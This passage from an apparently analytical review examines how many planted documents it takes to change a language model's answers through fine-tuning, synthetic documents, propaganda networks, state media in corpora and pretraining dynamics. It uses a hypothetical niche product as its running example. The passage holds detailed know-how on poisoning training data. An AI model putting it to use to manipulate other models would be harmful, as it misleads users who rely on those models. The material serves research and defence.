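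The gap between obscure and famous topics is smaller than the share view predicts. Obscure topics needed about 40% fewer planted samples to reach the same error rate. If Nvidia has even ten times as much genuine text as Lattice, frequency matching implies that Lattice should need 90% fewer. The results fit a weaker relationship better, like the one Kandpal and colleagues found between document counts and accuracy.

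The kind of text mattered too. At the highest dilution, 200 samples that all changed the same detail raised errors on famous topics by 32.8% more, in relative terms, than samples with errors scattered at random. On obscure topics, the advantage was 65.4%. To explain it, Peng and colleagues treat part of the model as a matrix W that turns a key k, such as "Nvidia's founding date", into a value Wk. Training on a false value v changes the output for that key by an amount proportional to

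v − Wk.

When every sample contains the same false value, these changes add up. When the false values differ, they mostly cancel.

These experiments all used fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters in a finished chatbot, using questions much like the test questions, and then tested it with no further training. Text planted in a pretraining corpus has none of these advantages, because it is mixed with billions of other tokens and its effect has to survive post-training. The gap between famous and obscure topics may carry over to pretraining, but there is little reason to expect that 200 samples would be enough.

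### Why a famous topic might resist

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. First, a model that trains on a fact very often may store it in several places, so that overwriting one copy leaves the others intact. Second, Nvidia's many connections to related things, such as graphics cards and gaming, may help the model recover the right answer.

The experiments tested redundancy by comparing models of different sizes. Errors rose more in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models with 70 or 72 billion, by 37.2% in relative terms on famous topics and 63.6% on obscure ones. Models compressed by cutting parameters also did worse than the originals, by 17.6% on famous topics and 25.5% on obscure ones.

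These results fit poorly with the explanation they are meant to support, that famous facts are safer because the model stores spare copies of them. If that were so, shrinking the model should hurt famous facts most, but in both comparisons it hurt obscure facts more. Obscure facts may have suffered more because they had fewer copies to begin with, since a fact stored in ten places remains after losing five, while a fact stored in two places is gone after losing both. But then the explanation would have been consistent with either result.

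The evidence on association is also mixed. Peng and colleagues found that planting errors about Nvidia and its rival AMD together did 26.1% more damage than planting errors about Nvidia alone, but obscure topics showed no such effect. Errors planted only about Nvidia also raised errors about AMD by about 15 points, while the rise for neighbours of obscure topics stayed under 7.5 points. So famous topics do seem to be connected inside the model, but the connections spread the damage in these tests, and the paper did not show that they protect anything.

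### The opposite result

Churina and colleagues found the reverse under continual pretraining, where common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. The two results may be compatible, because the measures differ. They used the log-likelihood preference, which has no upper limit, while the other result is an error rate, which can't go above 100%. Here is an invented example with a famous fact that starts out secure and an obscure one that doesn't.

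| | Famous fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the true answer, before and after | +6 to +1 | +1 to −2 |
| Fall in preference | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of the false answer, before and after | 0.2% to 27% | 27% to 88% |
| Rise in probability of the false answer | 27 points | 61 points |

The famous fact moves more on one measure and the obscure fact on the other, although the model is the same.

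But a confident start can't be the whole explanation, because Churina and colleagues identify the most affected facts by how negative the preference became, and a fact that starts higher should, if anything, finish higher. The number of false texts may matter more, since hundreds about each fact could outweigh any initial advantage. The lack of unrelated clean text in Churina and colleagues' corpus is a weaker explanation, because Peng and colleagues found their gap both with and without such text.

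The choice of facts is a more serious problem. Even the specialised ones, such as the atomic number of gold, appear in many textbooks, and none is as obscure as the year Lattice was founded. The question-by-question results are also hard to interpret. Churina and colleagues identify the questions at each end of their ranking by number, and two of those numbers match questions printed elsewhere in the paper. One asks for the fastest animal and the other for the rubber object that hockey players hit. Both are everyday facts, yet they are at opposite ends of the ranking. The result is a reason for caution about well-known facts but provides little evidence about niche firms.

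### Planting claims with synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues studied false claims that faced very different amounts of opposing text. They generated their synthetic documents with a method that one of them, Rowan Wang, had developed with other colleagues earlier in 2025. A language model writes thousands of varied texts that take a false claim for granted. The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter chatbot Llama 3.3 and 24 claims of four kinds.

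| Kind of claim | Example | What opposes it in the original training text |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing |
| A recent event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the breakaway LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Related knowledge, on inspection |
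| An absurdity | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first row resembles a new product, the last row resembles a capital city, and the middle rows only loosely resemble a niche firm.

Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. The chatbot usually began to adopt the planted answer between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With 10,000, it reliably gave that answer to direct questions about the recent events and the technical falsehoods, while adding more documents continued to strengthen the effect for the absurdities. So a claim with more against it needed more text. But even 2,000 documents is ten times the 200 samples that Peng and colleagues used. Their training samples closely resembled the test questions, and they counted any error as a success, so 200 probably understates how many ordinary documents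 their attack would need.

Claims that nothing contradicted also most resembled ordinary knowledge inside the model. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true from false. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

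However, a model can have expectations about a subject it has no text on. Slocum and colleagues had picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false version was often the likelier guess. One of the real events was the fall of the Assad regime, and a model trained before it happened would expect the regime to still be in power. The clean model therefore already favoured many of the false versions, which partly explains the high scores after training. A model with no text about the Brellin will also have expectations about kitchen water filters. A claim that the Brellin needs a new cartridge every few months would probably be easy to plant, while a claim that it never needs one might be much harder.

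The results across all 24 claims support this. Planting worked better when the false answer was more probable before training. On most tests, this starting probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims (r² near 0.6). Thin coverage may matter mainly because it leaves the true answer only slightly more probable than the false one. It is hard to be sure with so few claims, because those with the most text against them were also the least plausible. Separating the two effects would require planting equally surprising claims about famous and obscure firms.

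When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, the model learned the planted claims about equally well. This is more evidence against the simplest version of the view that the kind of text determines a model's default answer. However, the documents all agreed, so the experiment didn't test whether a good source outweighs a bad one when they conflict.

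Longer reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B reject six claims that Slocum and colleagues had planted in it. Having the model produce up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering barely changed how often it gave the planted answers. Claims planted with fewer documents may be less durable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 documents per claim for its main models, but also tested a variant with 200 to 500 documents per claim, in which the prompt stated the claim as well. This variant gave up the planted answer more readily under repeated pushback in conversation. The two methods differed in more than the number of documents, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of that number.

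Slocum and colleagues also contradict Peng and colleagues on model size. In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the planted claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues used far more text, so they might have missed a resistance that appears only with small amounts. Even so, the conflict is another reason to doubt that spare storage in large models protects famous facts.

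### Surprise and spillover

A planted claim can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested whether this effect is predictable before training. They wrote 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary text, and then asked unrelated questions of the same type, such as what colour sand or polluted water is. After training on the text about joy, the model sometimes answered vermilion.

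They measured the spillover as

S = average of (P_after / P_before),

where P is the probability of the keyword after each unrelated prompt. The best predictor was how surprising the keyword had been in its own text before training. If the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand, it tended to spill over, and above that level it hardly did. This held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), and the researchers saw it during continued pretraining on Wikipedia as well as during fine-tuning. Three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough for the pattern to appear.

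Surprise seems to be a cause of the spillover. Sun and colleagues took the texts that had caused the most spillover and made the keyword less surprising by leading up to it more gradually. The median spillover fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statements. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. Spillover grew as PaLM 2 memorised the text, but this link did not appear in Gemma or Llama.

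This experiment suggests that side effects differ between famous and obscure subjects, although it did not test whether obscure subjects are easier to change. A model that has learned Nvidia's founding year should assign a low probability to a false one, while a false year for Lattice may be about as probable as the true one. If so, false text about the famous firm would disturb more of the model's other answers, as Peng and colleagues found with AMD. Association could also explain that result, and neither experiment separates the two explanations. Sun and colleagues found much less spillover when the prompts concerned a different type of thing, such as jobs instead of colours. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar decline with distance for political views, after fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations.

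A planted claim about the Brellin could therefore be harder to notice than one about a capital city, even if both took the same amount of text to plant. If the claim is unsurprising, the model's other answers may show no sign of the change.

### Which cases have pretraining evidence

The most direct evidence is about subjects that are already well covered, and it shows that pretraining can change a model's default answers about them, at least in the conditions tested. Graf and colleagues shifted preferences between famous companies by planting text while pretraining models from scratch, although much of the effect disappeared in post-training. Tian and Rizoiu used continual pretraining to get models to name false capitals.

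The closest evidence on new products comes from experiments with invented subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, and the models learned facts about them. This is ordinary learning, and there is no reason to think a model would learn about a new water filter differently. The backdoor experiments also show that a few hundred documents can teach a model what follows a string when no other text competes with them. But no published pretraining experiment appears to have measured how few pages in a realistic web corpus would lead a model to judge a new product favorably, or whether that judgment would survive post-training.

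The claim about niche firms rests on inference. Peng and colleagues compared famous and obscure subjects only in fine-tuning, and Kandpal and colleagues measured how much text a model needs to learn a fact, not to replace one it has already learned. It is reasonable to infer from these studies that a model's default answer is easier to change for an obscure firm than for a famous one. But the only direct estimate of the difference is 40% fewer samples, which is much too small a reduction to support the idea that a few pages about a niche firm would be enough.

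## Whether thinly covered topics are easier to move: cases from the web

Chatbots sometimes repeat claims soon after someone publishes them on a few web pages, even though no reliable source covers them. News reports often call this poisoned training data, but in most cases the chatbot probably found the pages by searching the web. Most of these incidents therefore probably don't supply the missing evidence that a few pages can change a model's default answer through pretraining.

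### Telling the two routes apart

The most direct check is to ask the question with search switched off. An open model is best for this because researchers can run it themselves and know exactly what is in the prompt. A commercial chatbot may have searched even if its reply contains no links.

Dates can rule out pretraining as the source of a claim in a model's answer. A model's pretraining text ends at its cut-off date, so a page published later can't have affected its pretraining. Developers also need time to collect text, train a model and release it, so a claim that appears in answers within days of publication almost certainly came from search. A page published before the cut-off may have been in the training data, but its date doesn't prove that it was.

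Researchers can also look for the page in Common Crawl or in an open corpus built from it. If the page is there, a developer could have trained on it, though filters may have removed it before training.

Even a model that passes all these checks may not have got its answer from the page. Models often answer when they have no information, as with Kalai's birthday, and a question that names an invented thing can lead the model to treat it as real. Ruling this out requires an estimate of how the model would answer without the page. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without one page, but they could compare versions with training cut-offs before and after the page appeared. They could also ask about a second invented thing that nobody has written about.

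### An invented ranking and an invented disease

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain described a test in which he spent 20 minutes writing an article and published it on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put him first, and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Futurism reported that in less than 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked about the topic, but Claude was not fooled. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, so one page could easily dominate it.

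The test worked through retrieval, because a day is far too short for a page to get into a model's training. Schneier (2026) nevertheless discussed it in a blog post called *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A reader's comment on the post, dated 25 February, quotes the chatbot Grok describing the article as deliberately fake. If the quotation is accurate, news coverage had supplied the missing information within days, and it could affect a chatbot's answer that quickly only if the chatbot looked the subject up afresh.

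The case of bixonimania is less clear. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented this eyelid condition and blamed it on blue light from screens. In early 2024, they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes chatbots' answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

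Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text gets from Common Crawl into language models, and she describes the results in those terms in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. But the April answers are unlikely to have come from training on the planted texts, the oldest of which was at most a few months old. One of the two preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), was not online until 6 May, so it can't have contributed to those answers. The chatbots most likely found the other texts through search, although a chatbot asked about bixonimania by name might also have answered as if it were real without finding anything.

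Her account also shows that the answer depends on how the question is put. When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned screens and blue light. The invented name appeared almost nowhere else on the web, but much genuine medical text covers sore, pink eyelids. A planted page about the Brellin might likewise determine what a chatbot says about the Brellin but have little effect on which water filter it recommends.

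Chatbots were still mentioning the disease in 2025, but it is unknown whether they had learned about it in training or found it through search. By then a model could have trained on the planted texts, and a peer-reviewed paper had cited the work as if it were genuine. No one appears to have published answers collected with search switched off. That test would be hard to run now because newer training text will include the many reports that the disease is a hoax.

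### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 (cited in the AI Incident Database). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories (The Decoder). Meduza (2025) covered the findings under a headline about flooded training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

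Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both NewsGuard's rate and its explanation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that endorsed it. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The two audits used mostly different questions, so the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and this 5% has no single explanation.

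The citations were concentrated on narrow questions. The percentages in this table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims (3 questions) | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard (5 questions) | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
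| Narrow claims from Pravda stories (5 questions) | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda where good sources are missing, and that successful seeding of training data would have produced citations across all types of question. This is reasonable evidence that thinly covered claims are more exposed in web search, though the sample is small and Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

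The argument is much weaker when applied to training data. Every prompt asked for a list of sources with links, which encourages a chatbot to search, and a citation is evidence of what it found. A model that had learned a false claim in pretraining could repeat it without citing anyone. The concentration on narrow questions doesn't count against training either, because if the share view is right, planted text should work best on narrow claims.

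Gaps in search results also don't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. Gemini's false answers might have come from other web pages, from training or from guessing, and the audit can't show which. Alyukov and colleagues didn't test for guessing, but they consider it unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims.

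The same case can involve both a data void and manipulation, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up, and treats some of this as deliberate. Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists could fill voids on purpose but doubt that this describes Pravda, which republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Pravda's aims do not change how its pages affect a model.

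### What the archive holds and what a model remembers

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, provides better evidence on the route in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found only 37 articles as of November 2024. The chatbots that the two audits tested in early 2025 therefore probably learned little from that site through Common Crawl. They could still have learned the same claims from the outlets that Pravda copies, or from the site itself through the crawlers that some developers run.

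By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of the site's articles. DFRLab predicts that this will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, citing the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model. That finding concerned a backdoor, whereas the 40,000 articles have no trigger and cover many subjects, some of which Western media also report on at length. The prediction may prove right for narrow claims, but nobody has tested it. DFRLab looked for a large open model recent enough to test and found none.

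DFRLab tested whether an older model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, had memorized a piece of Russian propaganda. The model is open and has had no post-training, and its training text ends in December 2023. DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article in which RT, a Russian state broadcaster, promoted a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023.

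This is good evidence that the article reached the model through training, but not evidence about the model's default answer. A model can complete a propaganda article from its first line and still answer that the story is false when someone asks about it. DFRLab did not compare the model's answers to ordinary questions with those of a clean baseline.

The amount of archived text did not predict how much the model could recall. Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab concludes that archived pages do not always reach a model, and Meta's filters may have removed these. Or Llama may have trained on the pages without memorising them, since models memorise text far more readily when it is repeated.

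In a result closer to the case of a niche firm, the model reliably reproduced a public relations company's phone number and web address when given its name. Both had appeared in press releases, so promotional text about an obscure company can evidently leave facts in a very large model. The test doesn't show how many copies of the press releases that took. A phone number also has no competing evidence to overcome, so the result doesn't show whether press releases calling a firm reliable would lead the model to recommend it.

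### State-coordinated news in Chinese

The strongest field evidence concerns text published for people, not models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

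About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents matched (1.64%), which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, so the corpus-wide figure greatly understates how much of the text on these topics follows the state's wording. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had copied or quoted the rest, so excluding official sites would leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

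Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on state-coordinated media by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from those sources. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as large a share as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

The researchers then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web text. They post-trained every version on the same English instructions and had GPT-4o compare each one's answers with those of a version that had received only the post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

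Other state-controlled news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy, whereas the model trained on the same number of general web documents still answered yes. All three sets had the same number of documents, so the results give some support to the view that the kind of text matters, although the sets differed in content as well as style.

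Waight and colleagues saved the model after every 100 batches of 64 documents, so 6,400 articles was the first point at which they could test it, and fewer might have been enough. But the articles came at the very end of training, where, as the researchers acknowledge, text tends to have more influence than it would if scattered through a corpus. The 80% figure also doesn't measure how large each shift was.

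Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese changed answers in Chinese the most. Among the other languages and scripts tested, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which matches the order of how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also shifted.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each came from. Nine human judges chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on questions that were not about China. When a language model judged instead, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The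 study also covered 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In those with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government when asked in the country's main language than in English.

State-coordinated news is only one possible cause of these differences. Chinese writing about China may be more favourable in general, censorship removes critical text from the web, and developers may post-train their models differently in each language. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone and base their argument on all of them together. I would put most weight on the Llama experiment because the researchers controlled the text used in it.

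### Which cases pass

| Case | Answered without search | Text older than the cut-off | Text found in an open archive or corpus | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking, 2026 | No | No | Not reported | No |
| Bixonimania, April 2024 | Not reported | Very unlikely | Not reported | No |
| Pravda audits, 2025 | No, or not reported | For some claims | Few English pages by late 2024 | No |
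| RT article in Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commercial models asked in Chinese and English | Probably | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Llama 2 with added Chinese news | Yes | Researchers added it | Researchers added it | Yes |

Only the Llama 2 experiment passes every check, and it is a laboratory test of text from the web, not a real-world incident. The RT article qualifies as evidence of memory. The hot-dog ranking and the Pravda citations are evidence about search, where thin coverage clearly makes answers easier to change.

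The Llama 2 result may still be relevant to thin coverage in pretraining. Although China's leaders are a well-known subject, Llama 2 had trained on very little Chinese text, so the added articles had little competing evidence in that language. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1. Running it on models that differ only in how much Chinese text they had already trained on would show whether the same 6,400 articles have less effect when there is more competing text.

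## Whether repeated copies count as much as varied wordings

Most of the Chinese web documents that matched state-coordinated news came from other sites that had copied or quoted it. Copies raise the number of documents, but a model may learn less from the hundredth copy of a text than from the first. The maker of the Brellin filter could post one paragraph on 250 pages, or 250 customers could each describe the filter in their own words. Experiments on how models learn facts suggest that these two sets of 250 documents would have different effects, although the size of the difference depends on how the developer trains the model.

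### How a fact builds up

Each batch of training text that states a new fact slightly raises the probability the model assigns to that fact. The model loses part of this gain as it adjusts to later batches about other things. If the fact comes up again before the gain is gone, the next increase starts from a higher level. After enough encounters, the probability may be high enough for the model to state the fact when asked.

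Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this process step by step. They continued pretraining saved versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters on OLMo's usual data. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into some batches. The models trained on 40 of these passages once, another 40 ten times as identical copies, and a further 40 ten times in different wordings. The repeats were 100 training steps apart, and each step used a batch of about 4.2 million tokens. The researchers then trained the models for 1,500 more steps on ordinary text.

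The models were tested on sentences with the last few words removed. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were rewordings, and some required the model to combine several statements. The models were scored on the log-probability they assigned to the missing words, not on text they generated.

After each encounter, the log-probability jumped and then declined. In the 7-billion-parameter model, copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences. But the gains from copies faded faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last encounter the two groups were at a similar level. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones, so it depended less on the exact wording.

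The jump was largest at the first encounter and roughly constant after that. It was also larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from the same planted text. Versions of OLMo saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained about equally from each encounter.

### How quickly the gain fades

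To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gain that remained t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the missing words, "before" is the moment before the first encounter, and "peak" is the highest value shortly after the last one. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain has gone. When they plotted R against the logarithm of t, it fell in nearly a straight line:

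R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a is the steepness of the line. It was 0.25 for copies and 0.23 for paraphrases on reworded sentences, in the 7-billion-parameter model saved after 500 billion tokens.

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but its other figures show that it is 10. It estimates that the gain from copies reaches zero when the logarithm of the number of tokens is 10.98. With natural logarithms, that would be about 59,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch, yet the researchers could still measure the gain hundreds of batches later. In base 10, it is about 95 billion tokens, or 23,000 steps, which fits the rest of the data. Between 100 and 1,000 steps after the peak, the model therefore loses 25 percentage points of its peak gain from copies and 23 points of its peak gain from paraphrases.

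A two-point gap is small, and it does not appear consistently in other runs. The table gives the results for reworded sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model, with the paper's logarithms converted to token counts.

| Pretraining so far | Sequences per batch | Decay constant: copies | Decay constant: paraphrases | Tokens until the gain is gone: copies | Tokens until the gain is gone: paraphrases |
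|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 72 billion | 275 billion |
| 500 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion | 87 billion |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 2,048 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 214 billion | 295 billion |
| 500 billion tokens | 128 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.1 billion | 2.5 billion |

In the second row, the gain from paraphrases would run out slightly sooner despite its lower decay constant, because its line starts lower. Gains from paraphrases faded slightly faster than those from copies at all three stages of pretraining when batches were small, and they also faded faster in the 1-billion-parameter model saved after 500 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the larger model trained with large batches. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that ten copies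 and ten paraphrases leave a fact at about the same level.

Batch size made a much larger difference. Cutting it to a sixteenth reduced how long the gain lasted, measured in tokens, by a factor of 30 or more. Most of that reduction came from small batches using fewer tokens per step. Measured in steps, the gain from copies lasted about half as long, falling from about 23,000 steps to 12,000. The small-batch runs also restarted the optimiser (the part of the training program that keeps running averages of recent adjustments), which may have contributed.

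### Text that comes too rarely to build up

If a model always loses everything it gained from one encounter with a fact before the next encounter, the fact never becomes more probable, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues define a fact's "learnability threshold" as the longest interval between encounters at which its probability can still build up. They suggest that this threshold explains why models learn so little about rarely mentioned entities.

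For example, the later OLMo models have 7.4 trillion tokens of pretraining data. If 250 documents about the Brellin were spread evenly through them, they would be about 30 billion tokens apart. Twenty documents would be 370 billion tokens apart, which is longer than any estimate in the table. On these figures, a model could gradually learn a fact from the 250 documents but not from the 20.

A fixed number of documents may therefore not be enough for every corpus. As the corpus grows, the same documents end up further apart, and their spacing would eventually exceed the threshold. The backdoor experiments could not have detected this, because even in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the 250 planted documents were only about a billion tokens apart. However, developers often use larger batches for larger models, which would raise the threshold and offset some of the increased spacing.

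The threshold is still a hypothesis. Chang and colleagues followed the gain for roughly 1,500 steps, or about six billion tokens, so an estimate of 295 billion tokens extrapolates almost 50 times beyond the data. If the real curve levels off above zero, there is no threshold. They warn that the true interval may differ from their estimates and probably depends on how much related text the corpus contains. A model trained on thousands of pages about other water filters may retain a fact about the Brellin longer than one about the government of Mars.

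If a model trained on all its pages about the Brellin within a few hundred steps and on none afterwards, about 34% of the peak gain would remain after 1,000 steps and 9% after 10,000, according to the fitted line for copies in the second row. A steady supply of pages would produce a lower peak but keep restoring the gain until training ended.

But pages published in a burst need not appear in a burst during training, because shuffling the corpus spreads them out. A model that the developer later trains from scratch has no earlier training to forget, so the pages affect it only if its corpus still includes them. Bursts matter more in continual pretraining on recent text, where pages from the same week may appear close together and near the end of training.

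### Why a memorised text may not give an answer

A model can memorize a text and still fail to answer questions about it. In an earlier part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
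|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but they had trouble answering questions about it. More repetition did not solve this problem. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times and still failed on most of the questions.

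Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to where the model stores the fact. When each person had only one biography, the facts always came in the same order, so the model could learn to predict a person's employer from the sentences about their birthday and university. A probe reading the model's internal activity just after the name could then identify the employer only about 2% of the time, compared with almost every time when each person had five varied biographies. Questions usually give only the name, so the model can answer them only if the fact is tied to the name.

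Suppose the paragraph on all 250 pages names the Brellin once, describes its housing and flow rate, and then says that the cartridge lasts six months. A model might be able to complete the paragraph but not say, when asked, how long a Brellin cartridge lasts.

In practice, one wording may do better than this. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and left the original people with one. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the added text had to be similar in form. The web has many varied reviews of other household products, so a model may have learned to tie such facts to a product's name before it trains on text about the Brellin. Including questions and answers in pretraining also helped, and ordinary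 web text contains these too. When pretraining included them for half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, with only one biography per person.

Later in the series, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store. They counted an exposure each time the training text presented a fact, whatever the wording. Models stored up to about two bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about one bit with 100. The details of one invented person come to about 48 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly four million people at 1,000 exposures each and two million at 100. These are limits on how much a full model can hold, so they don't mean that a model needs 100 exposures to learn one fact about a water filter.

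Models stored only slightly less information when a biography was repeated word for word 1,000 times than when it was written 1,000 different ways. Identical copies can therefore add about as much stored information as varied wordings, even when the model can't use the facts to answer questions.

### Learning to recall

A model has to learn how to look up facts about individuals before it can learn the facts themselves. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* by training a 44-million-parameter model on similar invented biographies. The model soon learned which employers and birthplaces were common overall. Its predictions then stopped improving for a while, and were no better than those of an ideal model that knew nothing about any particular person. It began to learn where each person worked only after this plateau.

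The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to a person's name when predicting a detail about them. To test whether this caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

The delay was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model learned to recall facts about the common people sooner and could then use the same mechanism for everyone else. But it took longer to learn about the rarest people, and if the frequencies were too uneven, it overfitted to the common ones. The best training mix was more uneven when there were more people to learn about or less time to train. Web text is also very uneven, so a model may start learning about the Brellin earlier but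 learn more slowly.

Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the finished model doesn't retain data it used before the plateau ended, so text planted before then would be wasted. This stage may be a small part of a long run. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo was past any such stage by 170 billion tokens, since it gained as much from each encounter then as later. The 1-billion-parameter version was still behaving erratically at that point.

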